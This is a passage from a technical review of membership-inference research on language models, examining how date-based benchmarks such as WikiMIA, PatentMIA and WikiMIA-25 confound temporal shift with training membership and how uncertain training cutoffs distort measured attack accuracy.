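The BookMIA result weakens the 2023 claim that GPT-3 had trained on many of the pirated books in Books3. The test behind that claim relied on the assumption that unseen older books score like unseen books from 2023, with about 20% of their snippets flagged. That assumption could be far off. In Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia test, a Min-K% threshold with a nominal FPR of 10% flagged 35% of unseen older articles. A shift of the same size would raise the 20% for books to about half. Books with just over half of their snippets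 flagged would then be unremarkable, though books with nearly all of them flagged would still be hard to explain unless GPT-3 had trained on them. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but the test is much weaker evidence of it than it appeared.

Meeus and colleagues did a similar check in their review, and preprints of the two papers appeared in the same week. They trained a random forest on word counts. On WikiMIA's 128-word texts it had an AUC of 0.994, and its most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". On two sets that contain fewer dates, its AUC was lower, at 0.60 for abstracts of arXiv papers and 0.61 for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In the abstracts, words such as "training" and "github" helped it identify the newer papers.

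Meeus and colleagues' own Project Gutenberg dataset had the worst result, with an AUC of 0.997, even though in 2023 they had matched the books' publication years. The library had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Das and colleagues noticed, for example, that links ending in ".htm" had become links ending in ".html". When Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. Older spellings such as "mediæval" and racial slurs were less common in the books the library added later.

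The same classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on random splits of seven Pile sources, as expected if members and non-members are alike. Meeus and colleagues then took six of these sources and ran old and new attacks, including five that other researchers had recently proposed as improvements. All the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.54. Their own attack on whole documents, which had reached 0.678 on arXiv papers in 2023, was also barely better than chance on a random split of papers.

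At least ten new attacks had relied on date-based data, so their results are in doubt. So are the conclusions of researchers who had used such data to judge whether watermarks protect training data, or whether a model had "unlearned" a text.

The problem persisted in newer benchmarks after the criticism. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, found that a blind attack reached an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA, while the best published attack reached 0.998. They also found blind AUCs of about 0.99 on several image benchmarks, so the problem isn't limited to text or even to dates.

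### PatentMIA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Min-K%++, proposed a new attack and a Chinese-language benchmark called PatentMIA in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*. The benchmark's members are snippets from 5,000 patents published before January 1, 2023, and its non-members are snippets from 5,000 patents with a priority date (roughly the date of first filing) after March 1, 2024. These dates are 14 months apart, but the gap between when the two sets were written is longer, because patents are filed before they are published.

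Their attack tries to correct for common words, which a model tends to predict confidently whether or not it has trained on the text. It gives each token the score

$$\alpha_t = -\,p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, \log f(x_t)$$

where $f(x_t)$ is the token's frequency in a large public corpus. A rare word that the model predicts with high probability therefore counts for more than a common one. The attack caps very large values and averages the scores over the first appearance of each word. On PatentMIA its AUC was 0.699 for one Chinese model and 0.689 for another, against about 0.64 for Min-K%.

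Zhang and colleagues won a Best Paper Award at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2024. By then the papers by Duan, Maini, Das and Meeus and their colleagues had been public for months. In *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, Maini and Suri (2025) objected that the benchmark had the fault those papers had described. Both had a stake in the matter, since Maini had led one of the earlier critiques and Suri had co-written another.

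They repeated both earlier experiments with the new attack. When it had to separate members from non-members in a random split of the Pile's Wikipedia text, its AUC was 0.542 for Pythia-6.9B, 0.492 for GPT-Neo-125M and 0.600 for GPT-NeoX-20B. The AUCs were higher, at 0.667, 0.689 and 0.637, when they compared held-out Wikipedia text with WikiMIA's articles from 2023, even though both groups were non-members.

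These results also fit the two-part sum. For Pythia-6.9B, adding the random-split gap to the gap between the two unseen groups gives a predicted AUC of 0.70 on the ordinary WikiMIA, and Zhang and colleagues reported 0.698. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the predicted AUC is 0.73 and the reported figure is 0.766. The match isn't exact, and the text lengths may differ, but it suggests that the attack detects some membership in the larger model and that the benchmark exaggerates how much.

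Maini and Suri didn't run the attack on the patents, so their case against PatentMIA rests on its design and on how the attack behaved on Wikipedia. A blind baseline on the patents would have settled the question more directly. Still, the two groups of patents are more than a year apart, so they probably differ in more than membership.

### Attempts to remove the shift

Several researchers tried to keep post-cutoff data but remove the differences between members and non-members. One way is to match the two groups on some measure of wording. *Nob-MIAs* (Eichler, Champeil and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Project Gutenberg books from 1850 to 1910, after discarding the library's preface metadata. Even then, a classifier using words and short phrases could distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.84.

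For each book, Eichler and colleagues measured the share of its seven-character sequences that also occurred in a separate set of members. They then added non-members one at a time, always choosing the book that brought the spread of these shares closest to the members' spread. This reduced the difference between the two groups by 84%, but the classifier's AUC fell only to 0.82, and the groups still differed on many other measures.

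Their second method used the classifier as a filter. They trained it on a sample of the books and, from the rest, kept those it classified with the least confidence. A new classifier trained on the selected books had an AUC of 0.58, a big improvement on average. But at a 1% FPR, it identified 6% of members, compared with 3% in the unfiltered set. Although the increase may be noise, since the filtered set had at most 600 non-members, there is no sign that the filter removed the easiest cases.

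Das and colleagues found the same weakness in LAION-MI, a benchmark for image models. Its developers translated foreign captions into English to use as non-members, then filtered them until a classifier had trouble distinguishing them from the members' captions. But a few of the members' captions contained Russian letters or a special space character that the translation program almost never produced. These rare characters hardly affect a classifier's average performance, but they let a blind baseline identify 8.9% of members at a 1% FPR.

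Filtering also leaves the books that look least typical of their own group, so an attack's score on them may not carry over to ordinary books. On Eichler and colleagues' filtered set, the best attack had an AUC of 0.634 for OpenLLaMA, down from 0.740 on unfiltered books. That is above the blind baseline's 0.58, and they regard the attack as effective. But it combines the scores of 52 simpler attacks using weights learned from labeled examples, so it might have learned a difference between the groups that their classifier missed.

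A blind baseline that fails to separate members from non-members doesn't rule out a shift between them. It shows only that one classifier, with one set of features and a limited number of examples, found no difference. A bag-of-words classifier, for instance, ignores word order, which affects a language model's loss. Meeus and colleagues therefore treat the blind score as a lower bound on the shift.

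Sample size also limits what a blind test can detect. With 1,000 texts in each group, the AUC of a random score has a standard error of about 0.013, so a blind AUC of 0.52 is hard to distinguish from chance. The loss attack's AUC on the random Wikipedia split was only 0.516, so a shift too small for the blind test to detect could be as large as the membership effect.

The most promising fix is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Meeus and colleagues took this idea from regression discontinuity design, which economists use, for example, to study the effect of a welfare program by comparing people just above and just below its income limit. For OpenLLaMA, they used arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their classifier's AUC was 0.534, with a standard deviation of 0.027, compared with 0.690 on their earlier arXiv dataset.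 The membership attacks were also close to chance.

Das and colleagues replied that a month can still matter. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and the submission deadline for ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, was March 8. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a label from the conference's template. These terms identify non-members. Clues to membership were weaker, but greedy selection found enough of them to identify 2.7% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. Both rates are low, though, and most of the shift seems to be gone.

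A narrow window works only for sources that continuously publish a lot of text, such as arXiv and news sites. Meeus and colleagues give crime novels as an example where it doesn't work. An auditor might find only a few dozen from the month after the cutoff, too few to measure the TPR at 1% FPR. Widening the window to a few years would supply more novels but bring back the shift. The result also applies only to texts from around the cutoff, whereas a publisher may care about an archive going back decades.

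The auditor also has to know the cutoff to within about a month. Meeus and colleagues could look up OpenLLaMA's cutoff because its training data is public. Eichler and colleagues consider the method impractical because declared cutoffs often differ from the real ones. With a window this narrow, an error of one month could mean that all the supposed non-members are actually members.

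## What a training cutoff is and how well it can be known

Many developers publish a single date for each model, usually called its "knowledge cutoff", which could refer to any of several things. Anyone who labels texts by date has to know which one it is, though the date alone is enough for a user who wonders whether the model was trained on news of a recent election.

In the strictest sense, a model's cutoff is its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. Non-member labels depend on this date. But the training data usually contains little about the few months before it, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. A corpus collected in July 2025 will contain much more about the summer of 2024 than about June 2025. Some developers therefore publish an earlier date, up to which the model's coverage of events is extensive enough to rely on.

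Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff is five months earlier than its training data cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page that compares several models, gives the reliable knowledge cutoff as February 2025. According to the help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic trained the model on data up to July 2025. A researcher who took February as the cutoff might use articles from that spring as non-members, although all of them could be in the training data.

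The data for different stages of training can also end at different dates. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the pre-training data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026. xAI used data from as late as June 2026 in what it calls "supplemental training" for Grok 4.6. An exam question from early 2026 could be in Nemotron's post-training data, but a researcher who knew only the pre-training cutoff would label it a non-member.

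### Old copies in new data

The date can also differ by source. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They tried to estimate it without looking at the training data.

For Wikipedia, they took 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity rises and falls with the loss, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. After dropping the most extreme 5% of values in each month, they averaged the rest and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Because the articles are the same in every month, the changes in topic that spoiled WikiMIA matter much less here.

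They checked the results against open corpora by searching for near copies of the articles and matching each copy to the closest monthly version. For Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile, perplexity was lowest on versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though its corpus includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

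This is mostly because of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl from 2023 contains a lot of old text, including Wikipedia articles that other websites copied years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023.

Developers try to remove repeated texts, a step known as deduplication, but Cheng and colleagues found that many copies survived because they differed in small details such as spacing or citation numbers. The developers of the Falcon models excluded wikipedia.org from their web corpus, but the corpus still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. The model trained only on that corpus had its lowest perplexity around January 2020.

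Even when deduplication works, it can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A second version of Pythia, trained with such repeats removed, had an earlier effective cutoff because older copies of Wikipedia from web crawls then made up a larger share of what remained.

This method has a serious limitation for membership inference because it finds the version that a model predicts best, which may be years older than the last version in the training data. If a researcher treated mid-2019 as RedPajama's cutoff and collected Wikipedia articles from 2021 as non-members, nearly all of those articles would be in the corpus.

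### Verb tenses and news questions

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, proposed a simpler test. They gave a model the prompt "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and measured the probabilities of the next word. The next word is more likely to be "was" or "were" for years in the past, and "is", "are" or "will" for later years. The estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones.

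Over 13 models that had not been through post-training, the average error was 0.85 years, or about ten months. The Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years on the same models, though the comparison is a little unfair because that method was designed to date one source. An error of ten months is still far too large for a benchmark that compares one month with the next. The estimate was wrong for nine of the 13 models, and too early for eight of those nine. Early estimates are the harmful kind because they lead a researcher to collect non-members from months the training data covers.

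The test's estimates also changed between training stages. For the smaller of two OLMo 2 models, the estimate was 2021 after the first stage of pre-training and 2023 after the shorter stage that followed. For the larger model, it moved from 2022 to 2024. Evidently, a small amount of newer text can have a large effect if the model trains on it last.

Both methods need token probabilities, which rules out many closed models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used a method that needs only text. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. By hand, they then picked out 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death, which left about seven a week. The model that drafted the questions also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which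 the average score fell abruptly. A few of the results were:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Date the model gave when asked | Dates when the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
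| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The last fall is close to the stated date for the first three models and seven to ten months before it for the other two. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with several falls may have gone through several phases of training with different data. That may be true of some models, but at least a dozen, from nine developers, have a fall in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all changed their data in the same month, so something about the questions or the news coverage probably made the questions harder from then on.

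A sudden fall may partly reflect post-training rather than the end of the training data, because developers can train a model to decline questions about recent events. Grok 4 declined 6.5% of the questions before its first fall and 77% after its last.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is the least reliable way to find it. Gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the one OpenAI states. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, the OLMo 2 models named different years before post-training, depending on how the question was worded. After post-training, they consistently named 2023, the most common year in their post-training data. A model's answer may therefore depend on which years appear in its post-training examples.

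Questions about news events can prove that a model's cutoff is at least as late as some date, but non-member labels require proof that it is no later. If a model without access to search reliably knows about unpredictable events from March, its training data must include text from March or later. If it knows nothing about them, the data may still include some text from March, but too little for the model to learn the facts. For an open-weight model, the release date is the latest possible cutoff, because nobody can add data to weights that are already public. Pęzik and colleagues note that the release date is less reliable for a model that people can reach only through the developer's service.

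### What developers state in late 2026

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card each give a single cutoff date. In October 2026, *Beyond Passing Tests* collected the dates stated by most of the other developers. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests models on human-written puzzles, also collected the stated dates for the nine models it covers.

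| Model | Stated cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 for reliable knowledge, June 2026 for training data | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 for pre-training | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open-weight) | September 2025 for pre-training, May 2026 for post-training | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
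| Llama 4 and Gemma 3 (open-weight) | August 2024 | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | June 2024 | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| Kimi K3 | April 30, 2026 or earlier | *Puzzling-Bench* |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai models | None found | *Beyond Passing Tests* |

Gemini 3.6 Flash is no longer Google's newest model, as Google now features the Gemini 4 family.

Of these developers, Anthropic distinguishes most clearly between what a model knows well and what it trained on. Its page for Fable 5.1 lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, and defines the first as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". However, the models overview refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both dates, and Anthropic (2026) gives neither there for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Nvidia instead distinguishes between pre-training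 and post-training data, which is more useful for membership labels. OpenAI lists a "knowledge cutoff" for GPT-6 Astra without explaining which kind of date it is.

Researchers don't always agree even on what a developer has stated. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from the Chinese company Moonshot, while *Puzzling-Bench* counts Moonshot's Kimi K3 as having one. The two sources that give a date for gpt-oss differ by a month. For AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, Pęzik and colleagues found two stated dates, March and August 2024.

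Cutoffs this recent also leave little text to test with. *Puzzling-Bench* has 23,777 puzzles, but only 254 were posted on or after May 1, 2026, which is after the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models. Only 56 of those 254 are in the test set, too few to measure the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

### Updates, search and guesswork

A benchmark's labels apply to one version of a model. If a developer trains the model further on newer text and keeps the name, some of the non-members may become members without the researcher knowing. To avoid such changes, OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions that customers can keep using. But the only snapshot it lists for GPT-6 Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. If a later version kept this name, researchers couldn't detect the change from the name alone, though the missing date isn't evidence that OpenAI has changed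 the model.

Google's *Gemini models* page listed a "knowledge cutoff" of January 2025 and a "latest update" of November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. An update can alter a model without adding newer text, so the ten-month gap doesn't show that the stated cutoff is wrong. Choosing non-members from text published after the later date is still safer, as long as the model hasn't changed since.

Search tools cause a different problem, because models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro Preview can search the web while answering. A model that has just looked up yesterday's article may reproduce whole sentences from it, and an attack that samples continuations would then count the article as a member of the training set. Estimating the cutoff from the model's answers to news questions would also give too late a date. Researchers can leave the search tool off when they use a developer's API, but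 they may have less control over when a consumer chatbot searches.

When a developer doesn't state a cutoff, researchers have to estimate it or use the release date instead. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models on questions about the ordinary meaning of words, listed the release date wherever the cutoff was unknown. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so it couldn't have trained on the paper's test data, which came from 2023. Ministral-8B came out in October 2024, so the best available answer for whether it had was "Maybe". Yin and colleagues (February 2026) mark their cutoffs for Llama 2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 as estimates, although Meta does state a pre-training cutoff for Llama 2.

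### What a wrong date costs

The formula for wrong member labels in WikiMIA extends to benchmarks with errors in both groups. $A$ is again the AUC that an attack would have with correct labels. Let $m$ be the share of supposed members that the model never trained on, and $c$ the share of supposed non-members that it did. A random pair of one supposed member and one supposed non-member is then one of four kinds:

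| The supposed member is really a | The supposed non-member is really a | Share of pairs | Chance that the supposed member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| member | non-member | $(1-m)(1-c)$ | $A$ |
| member | member | $(1-m)c$ | $0.5$ |
| non-member | non-member | $m(1-c)$ | $0.5$ |
| non-member | member | $mc$ | $1-A$ |

This assumes that a mislabeled text scores like any other text of its true class. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

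$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-m-c)(A-0.5)$$

A fairly good attack, with a true AUC of 0.75, can look nearly useless on an out-of-date benchmark. If 5% of the supposed members were never in the training data and the developer has since trained on 60% of the supposed non-members, then $1-m-c$ is 0.35 and the observed AUC is 0.59.

Even a slightly outdated benchmark can distort the measured AUC. Suppose a researcher tests Claude Haiku 4.5 using its February 2025 date as the cutoff, and takes articles spread evenly from March to December 2025 as non-members. The training data actually runs to the end of July, a period that covers half of those articles. If Anthropic collected four-fifths of that half, $c$ is 0.40, and the same attack has an observed AUC of 0.64.

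Members mislabeled as non-members lower the TPR at 1% FPR much more than they lower the AUC. If an attack scores every member above every non-member, but 10% of the supposed non-members are really members, the AUC falls only from 1.0 to 0.95. At 1% FPR, however, the threshold can flag only 1% of the supposed non-members, so it has to sit above the scores of nine-tenths of the hidden members. Since the correctly labeled members have the same score distribution, the attack misses nine-tenths of them too, and the TPR drops from 100% to 10%.

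A researcher who knew $m$ and $c$ could reverse the formula to recover the true AUC from the observed one, but nobody outside the developer knows these values for a closed model. Reversing the formula also magnifies the noise, by a factor of almost three when $1-m-c$ is 0.35.

A wrong cutoff date can also make an attack look better than it is. The formula assumes that all members score alike, but temporal shift means that older members may score higher than newer ones. This happened with RedPajama, whose training data included Wikipedia as of March 2023 but which predicted the 2019 versions better. If a model has trained on both halves of a benchmark but predicts the older half better, an attack will have an AUC above 0.5 even though the test contains no non-members.

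In Duan and colleagues' test with later Wikipedia articles, dates accounted for a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations in the loss attack's scores. The gap would probably shrink in a model that had also trained on the later articles, because their names and topics would be in its training data. If half of the gap remained, the AUC would be about 0.58, almost the same as the 0.59 in the earlier example, where the attack did detect membership and most of the non-member labels were wrong. A blind baseline would show that the two halves differ, but it can't show that the labels are out of date, because it doesn't use the model.

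## 2024 to 2026: datasets built for models with later cutoffs

Newer models have probably trained on the supposed non-members of WikiMIA and BookMIA, and developers keep retiring the closed models that those datasets could still test. Updated datasets can have the same problem. WikiMIA-24, the best-known update of WikiMIA, dates from August 2024 and takes its non-members from after March 1, 2024, so they cover about five months at most. The oldest Gemini model that Yi and Li could still use for their January 2026 paper was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a June 2024 cutoff, so its training data could include most of those non-members.

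Gemini 2.0 Flash was also shut down, on June 1, 2026 according to AI Tools History Archive, a record of discontinued products. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 between February and June 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Claude 3 Haiku has the date March 7, 2024 in its full name, so its training data almost certainly ended early enough for WikiMIA-24. Requests to retired models fail, so nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat an experiment on them. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to keep the weights and hopes to make old models available again.

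### WikiMIA-24

*MIA-Tuner* introduced WikiMIA-24, which is built the same way as WikiMIA but uses more recent non-members. It can therefore be used to test models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which were released too late for the original. WikiMIA-24 does not correct for temporal shift, and it widens the gap between members and non-members from six years to more than seven.

The same paper proposed an attack, also called MIA-Tuner, that learns from labeled examples. It puts a short sequence of trainable numbers in front of each text and adjusts them until a chat model answers "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members. For models without chat training, it adjusts them to widen the difference in loss between the two groups. On WikiMIA-24, its average AUC was 0.971 for chat models and 0.980 for the others, compared with 0.633 and 0.775 for the best earlier attacks. Sixty labeled texts were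 enough for an AUC above 0.95 on LLaMA 2.

These high scores may not reflect memorisation, because an attack that learns from labeled examples can learn any difference between the groups, including their dates. Emelyanov and colleagues' blind classifier reached 0.999 on the same dataset, so the groups differed greatly in ways unrelated to memorisation. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) later trained MIA-Tuner on members and non-members that they had matched in wording and, where they knew the dates, in time. Its AUC was 0.55. They used other models and texts, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier results, but such a large fall is hard to explain if the attack had mainly been detecting membership.

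### Two versions of the same article

Hallinan and colleagues made a more serious attempt to remove the shift with WikiMIA-2024 Hard, which they released in August 2025. Each member is the opening summary of a Wikipedia article as it stood at the end of 2016, and the corresponding non-member is the latest version of that summary, so both groups cover the same subjects.

They collected about 27,000 pages that already existed at the end of 2016 and had been edited at least once in 2024 or later. They kept a pair of summaries only if both had at least 25 words, their lengths differed by no more than 20%, and their edit distance was above 0.5. That presumably means more than half the characters would have to change to turn one version into the other. This left 1,040 pairs, and they used 1,000 of them.

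They then ran their sampling attack, which measures how much of the real text a model reproduces when asked to continue it, on both datasets:

| Model | AUC on WikiMIA-24 | AUC on WikiMIA-2024 Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125 version) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.67 | 0.61 |
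| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o's result drops from 0.83 on WikiMIA-24 to 0.55 on the Hard set, which is close to guessing, although the attack and the model are the same. This is probably because the Hard set removes the help that the attack was getting from dates. On WikiMIA-24, the attack prompts GPT-4o to continue articles about events that happened after its training data ended. That data can't include who won or how many people died, so the continuations overlap little with the real text. The older events may appear in hundreds of sources in the training data. The 0.83 could therefore show only that the data covered those events, whether or not it included those particular pages. The training data probably covers every subject in the Hard set.

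Another possibility is that two summaries of the same subject are hard to tell apart because they share facts and some phrases, so a continuation of one may match the other quite well. The edit-distance filter removed the near copies, which weakens this explanation. LLaMA-65B's AUC of 0.64 on both datasets also weakens it, because its AUC on the Hard set should have been about 0.5 if the pairs were inseparable.

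AUC may still understate how well an attack separates the versions, because it compares each member with every non-member, and nearly all of those are about other subjects. If nine-tenths of the variance in scores came from the subject and one-tenth from the version, and the 2016 version scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, the AUC would be only 0.56. Someone who compared the two versions of each article directly would identify the 2016 version 67% of the time. Hallinan and colleagues report only the AUC, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from variation between subjects.

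The non-member labels can also be wrong, because the procedure requires an edit to the page in 2024 or later but does not require that edit to change the summary. A summary last rewritten in 2019 would count as a non-member on such a page, even though GPT-4o's training data runs to late 2023. The member labels are doubtful too, because a developer who used only a recent copy of Wikipedia would not have the 2016 wording, except from old copies elsewhere on the web.

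Errors of this kind should affect models with later cutoffs more. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence of this in a test of Qwen2-7B. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.457 on the Hard set, which means that Qwen2's loss tended to be slightly lower on the newer versions. On the older LLaMA models, the same attack had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. The differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if Qwen2 had trained on many of the supposed non-members.

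The missing date signal probably accounts for most of GPT-4o's drop. The loss attack on LLaMA-65B also fell sharply, from 0.74 to 0.57, so the effect isn't limited to new models or sampling-based attacks. Wrong labels may explain why GPT-4o scored below LLaMA-65B on the Hard set. Running the attack on a model trained on neither version would be a useful control, since any AUC above 0.5 would then come from the wording alone.

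This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that newer models such as GPT-4o are more robust to membership inference. Hallinan and colleagues took this as a sign of better privacy protection. But GPT-4o looks more robust than GPT-3.5 only on the Hard set, and it looks much more vulnerable on WikiMIA-24. More recent training data would produce both results, even without any new privacy protection.

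### WikiMIA-25 and SimMIA

Yi and Li went back to comparing different events. WikiMIA-25 takes its members from events added to Wikipedia between January 2015 and December 2016, and its non-members from events added between March and September 2025. It has 759 pairs of texts at 32 words, 875 at 64 and 529 at 128, far more than WikiMIA had. Because queries to commercial models cost money, Yi and Li tested only 120 members and 120 non-members from the 32-word set, and set aside a few of the non-members for use in the attack. With so few texts, an AUC near chance has a standard error of about 0.04.

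Their attack, SimMIA, needs only the text that a model returns. Earlier sampling attacks ask for a long continuation, which tends to drift away from the original after a few words. SimMIA asks for one word at a time and always supplies the real text up to that point. For the word $x_i$ it collects $N$ guesses $\hat{x}_i^{(j)}$ and computes

$$s(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(x_i, \hat{x}_i^{(j)})$$

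where sim runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close two words are in meaning. A guess of "film" for "movie" therefore gets most of the credit. The attacker then repeats the procedure with a prefix $P$, made of several known non-members, in front of the text. The final score for a text of $L$ words is

$$s_{\text{SimMIA}}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\frac{s(x_i \mid P, x_{<i})}{s(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Yi and Li borrowed this ratio from an earlier attack called ReCaLL, which relies on the assumption that putting unfamiliar text before a passage disturbs a model's predictions more for members than for non-members.

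On the three closed models, they compared SimMIA with the older attack that counts shared runs of words, and with a version of SimMIA that gives credit only for exact matches:

| Model | Shared runs of words | SimMIA, exact matches | SimMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.626 | 0.808 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.570 | 0.774 | 0.754 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.657 | 0.902 | 0.757 |

At a 5% FPR, SimMIA identified 51% of members for Claude Haiku 4.5, 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21% for GPT-5 Chat. These would be impressive results for attacks with access only to text. But the GPT-5 figure is unstable, because Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.820 elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same test. They used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can point to a new version at any time, and warn that results for such models may change.

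SimMIA's best result, 0.867 on Claude Haiku 4.5, is also the most suspicious. Anthropic's stated training cutoff for the model is July 2025, so five of the seven months that supply the non-members fall inside its training period. If the events are spread evenly over those months and Anthropic collected all the articles up to the cutoff, about 71% of the supposed non-members are members. By the label-error formula, even a perfect attack would then reach only 0.64. For a perfect attack to reach 0.867, no more than about 27% of the non-members could have been in the training data. That is possible, because corpora contain little about the last few months before their cutoff, but SimMIA could also have reached this score by responding to how recent an event is.

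Yi and Li's own experiments on Pythia suggest that it does, at least partly. With the original WikiMIA and its usual prefix of non-members from 2023, SimMIA had AUCs of 0.701, 0.754 and 0.732 at the three text lengths. They then built the prefix from the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles. These are also Wikipedia text that Pythia hasn't trained on, so the attack should still work. The AUCs fell to 0.513, 0.497 and 0.522.

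Yi and Li attribute this to mismatched domains and recommend choosing non-members from the same domain as the texts being tested. A simpler explanation is that a prefix full of events from 2023 helps a model predict another article about 2023 but not one about 2014. The ratio would then separate new articles from old ones even if the model had trained on neither. Few of the held-out articles are about events, so they differ from the usual prefix in subject as well as date, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. Either way, the attack needs a prefix that resembles the non-members. Without the ratio, Yi and Li got AUCs between 0.537 and 0.574.

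WikiMIA-25 also makes it possible to see what happens when the non-members get newer and nothing else about membership changes. Pythia's training data ended in 2020. It cannot have trained on events from 2023 or from 2025, so an attack that detects membership should do about equally well on both datasets. These are Yi and Li's AUCs for Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts:

| Attack | WikiMIA (non-members from 2023) | WikiMIA-25 (non-members from 2025) |
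|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.635 | 0.730 |
| Min-K% | 0.695 | 0.773 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.700 | 0.727 |
| ReCaLL | 0.861 | 0.961 |
| SimMIA | 0.701 | 0.850 |

All 11 attacks tested on both datasets did better on the newer one. Some of the increases are within the noise of the small sample, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. For the loss attack, the gap between the average scores of members and non-members grew from about 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations. Hallinan and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. The loss attack on LLaMA-65B had an AUC of 0.68 on WikiMIA and 0.74 on WikiMIA-24. Each update of the benchmark has therefore made existing attacks look more effective against older models.

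### Newer papers and newer exam problems

Yin and colleagues built six datasets to suit recent models and cover more than Wikipedia. Two of them split texts by date. One uses arXiv papers, and the other uses problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

Their attack, the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), trains the target model further before scoring any text. The attacker splits each candidate text in two, gives the model the first part, samples up to 32 continuations, and rewards those that share words and phrases with the real second part. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Yin and colleagues expect this to bring out what the weights already contain without teaching the model much that is new, so members should become easier to reconstruct than non-members. To limit how much the model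 can learn from the rewards, the attacker also rewards it for matching any of seven endings taken from other candidates. A variant, ADRA+, gives the real ending more influence when a score such as Min-K% already suggests membership. After 30 to 200 rounds of training, the attacker samples again and gives the highest scores to the texts that the model reconstructs best. The attack takes far more computation than computing a loss, and it requires a model that the attacker can train.

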